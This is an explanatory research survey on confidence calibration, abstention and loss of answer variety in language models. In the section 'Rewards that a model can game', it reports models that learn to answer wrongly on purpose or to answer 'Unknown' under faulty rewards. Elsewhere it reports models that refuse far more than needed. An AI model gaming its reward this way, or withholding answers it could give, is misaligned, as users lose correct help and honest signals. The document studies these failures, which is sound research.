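Some tests have since started to penalise errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the testing company Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its score subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a refusal, which corresponds to t = 0.5. According to the news report *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the company then removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench from its main index and included AA-Omniscience among the replacements. Confident errors therefore lowered a model's place in a widely seen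 ranking. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's abilities and risks, also has a "net score" with a one-point penalty.

Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks surveyed, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Calibration error is useful, but it can't replace a penalty for wrong answers, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

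### Rewarding honest confidence

Penalising errors in a test changes which model a developer prefers. A developer can also put the incentive into training, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did with a method called RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

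reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the ordinary reward for correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score for that answer.

Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model reports 60% confidence, its reward is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.36 when it is wrong. The expected reward is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If the model reports 100% confidence, its reward is 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an expected reward of 0.20.

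In general, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of

p − p(1 − p) − (p − q)² = p² − (p − q)²

The model gets the highest expected reward by reporting its true confidence, p, as it does under the Brier score alone. That expected reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

Rewarding calibration could conflict with rewarding correct answers, because a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR this earns 0, which is less than the average of p² earned by an answer with a nonzero chance p of being right when the model states its confidence as p.

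The logarithmic score is also proper, but it fails here. Suppose the reward is 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A model that is honestly 60% sure can expect

0.6 × (1 + ln 0.6) + 0.4 × ln 0.4 ≈ −0.07

Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty set by a scoring rule. If it reports its true probability of being correct, p, its expected reward for correctness is also p. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is less than p whenever p is above 0. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty at 60% confidence is about 0.67, more than the expected reward of 0.60. The model would then do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and report 0% confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues proved that other proper scoring rules can replace the Brier score if their penalties stay small enough relative to the reward for correctness.

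For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which the dataset supplies along with several irrelevant ones. They removed one relevant paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

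Ordinary correctness-reward training gave 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03. On six other question sets that neither model had trained on, the average ECE was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR. The base model's average was 0.40 before either kind of training, so ordinary training made calibration worse on these questions.

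The ordinary model also had a Brier score of 0.37 on HotpotQA. A model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence would have the same ECE and Brier score, so a user could learn almost nothing from the ordinary model's stated confidence. RLCR lowered the Brier score to 0.21. A model with the same accuracy as the RLCR model that always stated 62% confidence would have scored about 0.24. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering the model's confidence overall, and a smaller part came from giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

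A developer can also train a second model to judge how likely the first model's answers are to be right. The best judge in the experiment had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other questions, but it required training and running two large models.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) later tested RLCR on three models of similar size. They trained the models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and other subjects.

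| Study | Model | Test questions | Accuracy, ordinary → RLCR | ECE, ordinary → RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0 → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Other | 53.9 → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9 → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Other | 47.6 → 46.0% | 0.50 → 0.20 |
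| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6 → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Other | 47.2 → 51.0% | 0.48 → 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B | Mathematics | 59.5 → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B | Other | 40.5 → 42.1% | 0.53 → 0.28 |

RLCR improved calibration in every case, but on unfamiliar questions the models' confidence was still about 20 to 28 points off. Accuracy fell by anywhere from almost nothing to seven points. The proof doesn't rule out such a drop, because it describes what earns the highest reward, not what a small model will learn in limited training.

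Lee and Lee reduced this drawback by also asking the model how confident it was in its reasoning. When the answer is right, their reward penalises any gap between the two confidence figures. When the answer is wrong, it penalises confidence in the reasoning as well. With this change, Llama-8B answered 56.7% of the mathematics questions correctly, and its ECE on the other subjects fell to 0.19.

### Rewards that a model can game

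Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models learn to answer wrongly when the reward favours it. One of their rewards doubled the Brier penalty in RLCR. The expected reward for an honest answer is then p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p, the model's chance of being right, is below 50%. For a model that is 40% sure, the expected reward is −0.08 for its best answer and 0 for a deliberate mistake. With the logarithmic reward, a deliberate mistake has the higher expected reward whenever the model is less than about 65% sure.

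The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on a variant of HotpotQA with some sources missing and compared the model's accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
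| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, because the model's chance of being right is most often below 50% on hard questions. By the end of training, models trained with such rewards sometimes just answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

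The damage depended heavily on the questions. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both faulty rewards drove accuracy almost to zero. On BigMath, an easier set, the doubled penalty had hardly any effect, so a developer who tested this reward only on that set would probably have missed the fault. When the researchers rewarded calibration but not correctness, accuracy fell almost to zero on every set.

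The logarithmic score is safe if its weight is small enough. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19, which removes the incentive to cheat for any confidence above about 0.5%, and found no sign of cheating. They also designed safe rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and most of the models they trained leaned in the expected direction. A developer of a medical assistant might choose one that punishes overconfidence more. However, the most cautious of these rewards reduced accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, even though in theory the model had nothing to gain from wrong answers.

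Another way to prevent gaming is to train only the model's stated confidence, so that training never rewards a worse answer. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the model write its answer, then adjusts the probability it gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100% to reduce the expected Brier score. Across five sets of questions, the average ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen 2.5.

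### Stating a threshold or a confidence

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the threshold rule that Kalai and colleagues had proposed as a training reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, with a random threshold in each prompt.

This worked badly. The model learned to refuse more often, but the threshold had little effect on when it refused. Even at t = 0, where it should always have guessed, it refused too much and often did worse than a model with ordinary training.

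Wu and colleagues then removed the threshold from the prompt and had the model state its confidence, p. A simple rule outside the model could then replace its answer with "I don't know" whenever p was below the user's threshold, t. To reward the stated confidence, they rescaled the threshold reward so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which keeps the break-even point at t. They then averaged this reward over every t from 0 to 1.

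A model with confidence p answers at all thresholds up to p and abstains at higher ones. If its answer is right, the thresholds where it answers contribute p to the average reward and those where it abstains contribute p − p². The total is 2p − p², which equals 1 − (1 − p)². If its answer is wrong, the contributions are −p and p − p², which add up to −p². These are exactly the rewards in RLCR, so RLCR can be read as training for a user whose threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

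Stated confidence worked much better. Wu and colleagues measured how much the log ratio of right to wrong answers rose when a model could abstain. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, their small model gained 0.806 and GPT-5 gained 0.207. The small model's training on mathematics gave it an advantage. But on SimpleQA, which it hadn't been trained for, its calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it answered far fewer questions correctly. A model can apparently learn to estimate its own accuracy even when it has little factual knowledge.

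### How current models perform

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks models from late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. It gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

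Artificial Analysis calls this last proportion the hallucination rate. Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%. Neither was among the top three for net score, so each must have answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly.

Which pattern is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. A hypothetical model that gets 60% right and has a hallucination rate of 4% would give wrong answers 1.6% of the time. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score about 58, well below Claude Fable 5.2. With a three-point penalty, it would score about 55, while Claude Fable 5.2's score would fall to 43.

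A model can also get a low hallucination rate by refusing to answer almost every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the next-lowest rate, 8%. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%.

Frontier models improved quickly on this test during 2026. In the spring, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis reported was 57%, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. Claude Fable 5.1 later got 67% right with a net score of 43, so about 24% of its answers were wrong, twice the share for Claude Fable 5.2. The test became harder in October, when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell.

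AA-Omniscience shows when models choose to answer, but not how well they state their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* measures this for models up to mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069, half that of Claude Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 0.086, compared with 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the newer generation, had the worst ECE of all, 0.344, and the human tester had the best. These figures don't show which training methods produced the improvements, and the strongest evidence for rewards like RLCR still comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

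### What caution costs

A model that abstains more will withhold some right answers. In the SimpleQA experiment, the safeguard of answering twice reduced Gemini 3 Pro's right answers by 10 percentage points and its wrong answers by 19. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. For GPT-5, the reductions were 7 and 30 points, so the safeguard was worthwhile even if a wrong answer did only a quarter as much harm as a right answer did good. Someone asking about a drug dose would want the safeguard for both models, but someone looking for a name to check in a library catalogue might prefer the guesses.

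Users rarely tell an assistant how confident it should be before it answers. The developer can set one threshold for everybody, or the assistant can give its best answer, state its confidence, and let each user decide whether to rely on it. The second option gives users more information, but it helps only if they notice the stated confidence and interpret it correctly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding doubtful answers may be better for users who disregard warnings.

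It can also be unclear which response should be rewarded. If the documents needed to answer a question are missing, the model could say "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess with almost no confidence. Tan and colleagues leave open which is better. If the marker counts every abstention as wrong, training will favour the guess.

All these methods need a person or program to decide whether an answer is right. Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers by exact match, so a correct answer in slightly different words counted as wrong. Such marking errors affect the model's confidence as well as its accuracy, because the model learns to predict what the marker will accept.

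The problem is greater for long answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood, but acknowledge that it would be natural to consider the number of falsehoods. If a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 36%. A model could report 36% confidence in the whole text, but the reader would not know which claims to check. It could also leave out the less certain claims, which would make the text more reliable but less informative.

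Wu and colleagues trained their model to give a confidence for each step of a solution, so that the interface could highlight doubtful steps. They had no labels for individual steps and used only whether the final answer was right. On the same measure as before, highlighting gained 0.183, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But this training still relies on mathematics problems with known answers, and an essay on the causes of a war has no final answer to check.

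Training for correct answers can also reduce their variety. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. RLCR rewards a model only for being right and for reporting its confidence honestly. In the earlier example, where three explanations have probabilities of 70, 25 and 5%, giving them with honest confidence reports yields average rewards of 0.49, 0.06 and 0.0025. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by giving every user the first explanation with 70% confidence, unless the training asks for several answers at once, as one extension of RLCR does.

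## How preference training removes less common answers

Preference training changes a model's behaviour using people's judgements of which of two answers they like better. People can usually make these judgements about poems or career advice, which they can't mark right or wrong as correctness-reward training requires. In its usual form, preference training can make a model almost always give the kind of answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred.

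### The three steps

First, raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Second, the developer fits a reward model, a program that scores responses, so that the gap between two scores predicts how raters will split. If a share p of raters prefers response A to response B, the best-fitting gap is

reward of A − reward of B = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even split gives a gap of 0, and a split of 80 to 20 gives ln 4, or about 1.39.

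Third, the developer trains the language model to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The starting model is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. The new model's distance from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable a response has become, averaged over the new model's responses. The penalty on this distance, weighted by β, keeps the model from producing strange text that happens to score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but in theory it has the same best solution.

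### From a majority to near-unanimity

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what that best solution does when raters disagree:

final probability ∝ starting probability × p^(1/β)

If a share p of raters prefer one answer to another, the fitted reward gap between the two is the logarithm of the raters' odds, p/(1 − p). The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β). With β = 0.1, the reward gap is multiplied by ten in the exponent, which raises the raters' odds to the tenth power.

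Suppose the starting model is neutral between two answers, and 80% of raters prefer the first, which is odds of 4 to 1. With β at 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, so the model favors the first answer by about a million to one. If the raters split 55 to 45, their odds of 1.22 to 1 become 7.4 to 1, and the model gives the first answer about 88% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even a 51% majority leads the model to give the first answer about 98% of the time.

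| Raters' split | Model at β = 1 | Model at β = 0.1 | Model at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51 to 49 | 60 to 40 | 98 to 2 |
| 55 to 45 | 55 to 45 | 88 to 12 | about 500 million to 1 |
| 80 to 20 | 80 to 20 | about a million to 1 | about 10⁶⁰ to 1 |

Starting with a model that usually gives the minority answer does little to preserve that answer. Even if the model gave it 99% of the time before preference training, the 80–20 split would produce odds of more than 10,000 to 1 against it afterward.

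The penalty for change is too small to prevent this. If a model starts out giving two answers equally often, always giving the one that 80% of raters prefer raises the average reward by 0.69, while the penalty, at β = 0.1, is only 0.07.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, which favours giving the top-scoring answer every time, and treats the penalty as a counterweight. It proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by that outcome's probability, so that common answers earn less. The formula fits the second explanation better, since a heavier penalty means a smaller exponent and more variety. But a heavier penalty also keeps the model closer to the starting model, including its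 bad answers. Slocum and colleagues' main objection is that β controls both the variety of answers and the closeness to the starting model.

With three or more answers, the one with the highest reward may not be the one most raters prefer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that treats preference training as a kind of election, explains that a freely fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn rival. Suppose 60% of raters rank a bold answer first, a bland one second and a poor one third, while the other 40% rank the bland answer first, the poor one second and the bold one third. The bold answer wins 60% of its comparisons. The bland answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the bold one and all of its comparisons with the poor one, so it wins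 70% overall and gets the highest reward. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted gap between bland and bold is about 0.31. At β = 0.1, a neutral model would then give the bland answer about 95% of the time, although most raters prefer the bold one.

Some disagreement is lost even before developers fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority's choice in each comparison, so a 55–45 split is treated the same as a unanimous one.

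### Rewarding variety separately

The KL penalty is the difference between two quantities. One measures how improbable the new model's answers are under the starting model, and the other is the entropy of the new model's answers, a measure of their variety. Slocum and colleagues give each its own weight in a method called Soft Preference Learning. The developer maximises

average reward + α × variety − β × improbability under the starting model

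and the best solution becomes

final probability ∝ (starting probability)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary preference training. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, an 80–20 split among raters becomes about 1,000 to 1 in the model's answers instead of a million to one, and a 55–45 split becomes 73 to 27. With α = 1 and a neutral start, the model's answers match the raters' split exactly.

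The researchers tested Soft Preference Learning on Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. To measure variety, they collected 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and compared them by embeddings, logical disagreement and content. They plotted each of these measures against three measures of quality, which gave nine comparisons with ordinary DPO at a higher sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality in all nine, and in six it also beat more refined sampling methods. When asked for stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept writing about a "Dr. Amelia". Raising the sampling temperature changed some names but also filled the text with non-words, whereas Soft Preference Learning changed the names and kept the text readable.

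Variety is also useful in mathematics, where a model can try a problem many times and a checker can pick out a correct solution. This table gives the percentage of GSM8K school mathematics problems that each version solved at least once. The second and third versions used the mildest increase in variety that the researchers tried here.

| Problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO, higher temperature | Soft Preference Learning |
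|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 |
| Medium | 1 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Medium | 128 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 |
| Hard | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Hard | 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 |

Soft Preference Learning outperforms ordinary DPO only on hard problems with many attempts. Ordinary DPO works better for an easy question asked once. Even on hard problems, the advantage of Soft Preference Learning was not reliable. When sampling also excluded very improbable words, DPO did best on GSM8K, while Soft Preference Learning did best on a harder set.

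The calibration experiments used two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA, and took the model's probabilities for the letters A to D as its confidence. The model trained with DPO had a higher expected calibration error than its starting model. The model trained with Soft Preference Learning at a larger α had a lower error than either, with accuracy similar to the DPO model's.

Despite these results, Slocum and colleagues don't recommend full proportionality. Quality fell as α rose, and the best results came from settings between ordinary training and α = 1. They suspect this is because the data is noisy. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of the preference datasets the study used, and other researchers attribute much of that to random error. If every rater prefers the better of two answers but one in five clicks the wrong button, a proportional model will give the worse answer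 a fifth of the time. A model trained the ordinary way will almost never give it, because that training overweights the majority, which cancels out the errors.

Developers can't tell which disagreements are errors from only one comparison per rater. Halpern and colleagues point out that a population of indifferent raters produces the same even split as one with two strongly opposed halves. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell such populations apart. Developers who want to keep real disagreement and discard errors therefore have a reason to collect several judgements from each person.

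Other methods favour variety when selecting training data. According to the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), DivPO selects rare, high-quality responses, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

### Raters' taste for typical text

Under the p^(1/β) formula, if raters are evenly split between two jokes, each joke keeps its starting share. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a second cause that would narrow the answers even then: raters may prefer typical text even when it is no better. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process.

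One study tested whether people rate more typical responses as more helpful. It used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers measured how typical each response was by the probability that a base model gave it, then estimated how much typicality added to the helpfulness rating. The estimated weight was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

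If w is the weight of typicality in the reward, equally good answers end up with probabilities proportional to

(starting probability)^(1 + w/β)

Suppose a starting model tells three equally good jokes 50, 30 and 20% of the time. With w = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 5, and the shares become 92, 7 and 1%. Because the jokes are equally good, the raters' taste breaks the tie in favour of the one that was already most common.

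The measured weights can't be used directly in this formula because they are based on the average log-probability per fragment of text, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response. The experiment also controlled only for correctness. Typical text may be clearer or better organised, so part of the apparent bias may be a sound judgement of quality. There is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't show how much of the lost variety this preference explains. Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the prompt rather than the training.

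### Where in training the variety goes

Both explanations concern preference training, but supervised fine-tuning comes first and can reduce variety more. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much answers varied in meaning after each training stage in three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, averaged over 15 tasks. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training (DPO) | Correctness rewards | Left at the end |
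|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version, which reasons before answering, had lost so much variety by imitating two other models that little was left for DPO to remove. The Instruct version had more variety before DPO and lost more of it during DPO. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and kept nearly all its variety, but it got only 50 to 61% of GSM8K problems right on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

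These figures rely on embedding distances, but the pattern went beyond wording. On story prompts, Think's vocabulary became more varied as the meanings of its stories converged. An automated judge also preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Think's largest losses of diversity included a 78% drop on PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested topics. The measure doesn't show which viewpoints disappeared.

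Other models lose variety at a different stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu, who found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training with DPO reduced it. After preference training, the answers to 40 to 79% of TruthfulQA questions all had the same meaning. The paper also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story about "Elias" and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that the markers that structure a chat also make responses to open-ended prompts more alike, even at high sampling temperatures.

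The Olmo results also show that real training can be far from the theoretical optimum. DPO removed 4 points of variety in one case and 23 in another, and it slightly increased variety on a few mathematics and programming tasks. Many of Olmo 3's pairs involved no raters, so there was no split among raters for the training to amplify. In general, raters see only a tiny sample of possible pairs, and the reward must generalise from it. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that a reward of limited form can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less.

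Slocum and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. In some of their mathematics tests they set α to 0.12, where the formula still turns an 80–20 split into odds of about 100,000 to 1. A model trained to that optimum would have behaved almost exactly like one trained with ordinary DPO, but the actual model solved noticeably fewer easy problems on the first attempt than the DPO model did.

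### Changing the data

If narrow examples cause much of the loss, broader ones should repair it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, using four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and three large opinion surveys. They told each model which demographic group to answer for, then divided the chance that two of its answers matched by the chance that two people in that group gave the same answer. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as the group's, and a ratio of 2 means the model effectively chooses from half as many answers.

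Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 human answers, all four models were within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on only a small amount of data could make the ratio worse, and the model that started closest to the human level rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered. On programming problems, two of the models initially wrote more varied solutions than people did, and fine-tuning reduced that variety towards the human level.

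In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that more fine-tuning examples made a model's stories less varied. This seems to contradict the previous study's result, but their examples came from a standard instruction dataset, not a sample of human answers. In both studies, fine-tuning moved the variety of the model's output towards that of its examples, which was low in the instruction dataset and at a human level in the sample of human answers. In a controlled test, Springer and colleagues trained models on stories with 5, 14 or 48 topics, and the models trained on more topics wrote more varied stories.

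In the same study, larger models lost more variety. Among Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, the larger base models wrote more varied stories than the smaller ones, but after instruction training the smaller models' stories were more varied. A likely reason is that larger models fit the narrow training examples more closely.

One remedy separates what a response is about from how the model writes it. During the first stage of training, each passage has short tags for details such as its topic, setting and characters, and the model learns to predict both the tags and the text. The fine-tuning examples also have tags, but the model learns to predict only the responses, so the tags it writes stay varied. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes tags, such as a location in Baghdad, and then writes a story to match.

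For the largest model Springer and colleagues trained, with 2.5 billion parameters, story variety was 8.56 in the base model, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with tags. The tags recovered about 85% of the loss, and average accuracy on standard tests hardly changed (62.3% against 62.4%). However, the developer has to include the tags from the beginning. When Springer and colleagues introduced them only during fine-tuning, most of the benefit disappeared. They haven't shown that the method works at the scale of current assistants, or that the variety survives a later round of preference training.

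Developers also train models on text that earlier models wrote, keeping only the best of it. If they select the text with the same reward every round, the model in theory converges on whatever scores highest on that reward. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when each round uses one of two rewards chosen at random, the first with probability q. They proved that the model can keep producing both the text that scores highest on the first reward and the text that scores highest on the second, in shares close to q and 1 − q. This requires that the model produce both kinds at the start, that each reward score its own kind clearly higher, and that all other text become less common. If the two rewards score similar text highly, the model converges on a compromise instead.

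One experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small images of ten kinds of object, with each reward favouring one kind. When the preferences had equal weight, the results, converted to effective numbers of kinds (Hill–Shannon diversity), were about 1.0 with one preference, 3.0 with two and 5.4 with five. When one of two preferences made only 30% of the choices, the effective number was again about 1.0, so a sizeable minority had almost no influence on the result. In a test with GPT-2, an old and small language model, two preferences for different text lengths kept the lengths varied, but this is little evidence about variety of ideas.

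### Raters' opinions and the truth

Slocum and colleagues call a model well calibrated when its answers match the split among raters. This is calibration to opinion, which can differ greatly from calibration to the truth. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an answer that repeats a popular misconception, but given the evidence it has only a 2% chance of being right. Ordinary preference training at β = 0.1 would make the model repeat the misconception almost every time, and a model that matched the raters' split would repeat it 70% of the time, both far above 2%. Comparisons also don't record what raters believe, because people may choose a response for its tone or length.

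The lower calibration error on MMLU and TruthfulQA doesn't remove this problem. The DPO model was overconfident, and a method that spreads probability more evenly will correct overconfidence whatever the raters think.

Concentrating on a model's most common answer can reduce accuracy. TruthfulQA questions target common misconceptions. When Karouzos and colleagues asked each model these questions 16 times and took the most frequent answer, every model's accuracy fell, because the models tended to converge on the misconception.

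Soft Preference Learning also applies the same α to every prompt, whether or not the prompt has a correct answer. An α that widens the range of names a model gives to fictional doctors therefore also raises the probability of battle dates that most raters rejected.

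## Getting several answers from one model

When an underweight patient has a fever and is coughing up blood, a doctor makes a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, such as tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis. A model whose answers became less varied in training may name only tuberculosis, however often people ask. To get the other diagnoses, a developer can change how words are drawn from the model's probabilities, ask for a list, choose a different model for each question, or train the model to give a set of answers.

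### Sampling less likely words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program draws one at random in those proportions. A setting called temperature, T, changes the proportions before the draw:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher one makes them more equal. Suppose the model gives "tuberculosis" 90%, "pneumonia" 6% and "bronchitis" 2%, while 200 nonsensical tokens share the last 2% equally. At a temperature of 2, the program takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Tuberculosis falls to 28%, but pneumonia and bronchitis rise only to 7% and 4%. The nonsensical tokens rise to a combined 60%, because each one gains a little.

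Developers therefore combine temperature with a cutoff that removes unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a certain fraction of the top token's. In the example, top-k with k = 3 would keep exactly the three diagnoses. It works there because all three rank above the nonsense and the developer knows there are three.

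Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that real models often fail to meet these conditions. They call a model order-calibrated if every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one, and shape-calibrated if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers it can lead to. Neither term has the usual meaning of calibration, which is a match between confidence and accuracy.

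The researchers tested the order on a story that Qwen3.5-35B had begun with "In". They forced different next tokens, let the model finish each story, and had a lower-precision version of the same model judge the results. The top-ranked token, "2045", led to a good story, as did "Obsidian" at rank 201 and "Darth" at rank 35,007, but the token at rank 208 produced the non-word "Ineeded". A cutoff loose enough to keep "Darth" would also let in many faulty tokens. Some of this disorder may come from judging errors, since the judge agreed with human annotators only about 81% of the time.

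Banayeeanzade and colleagues found such faults across 14 models. Across nine sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models, the larger models ranked tokens only slightly better. Cutoffs set so that at least 80% of the kept tokens were valid discarded most of the valid continuations, and larger models did not reliably keep more of them. The commercial model GPT-5.5 nearly always answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city.

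The model does assign probability to the missing alternatives. For the first two tokens of a text, the researchers drew only from tokens the judge had approved, then let the model continue normally. The average embedding distance between texts was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 with no cutoff. A product could not work this way, because the judge has to assess a completed text for every candidate token.

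Sometimes a model correctly ranks valid tokens above invalid ones, but the sampling cutoff keeps too many or too few. When Llama 3.1 named random US states, a cutoff set to the number of valid tokens at each step achieved full variety without errors. Ordinary cutoffs did worse because that number changes from step to step.

### How small losses compound

If a cutoff keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each step, the model can still produce 35% of the valid texts after 10 steps and only 0.5% after 50, because the shares kept at each step multiply.

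A looser cutoff preserves more variety, but errors also compound. If 1% of draws go wrong at each of 100 steps, only 37% of the texts will be error-free. To keep 90% of texts valid, the developer must keep the error rate near 0.1% per step, which leaves room for loose cutoffs at only a few steps. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved that if many steps force a choice between validity and variety, the share of valid texts that can be reached shrinks exponentially with the number of those steps.

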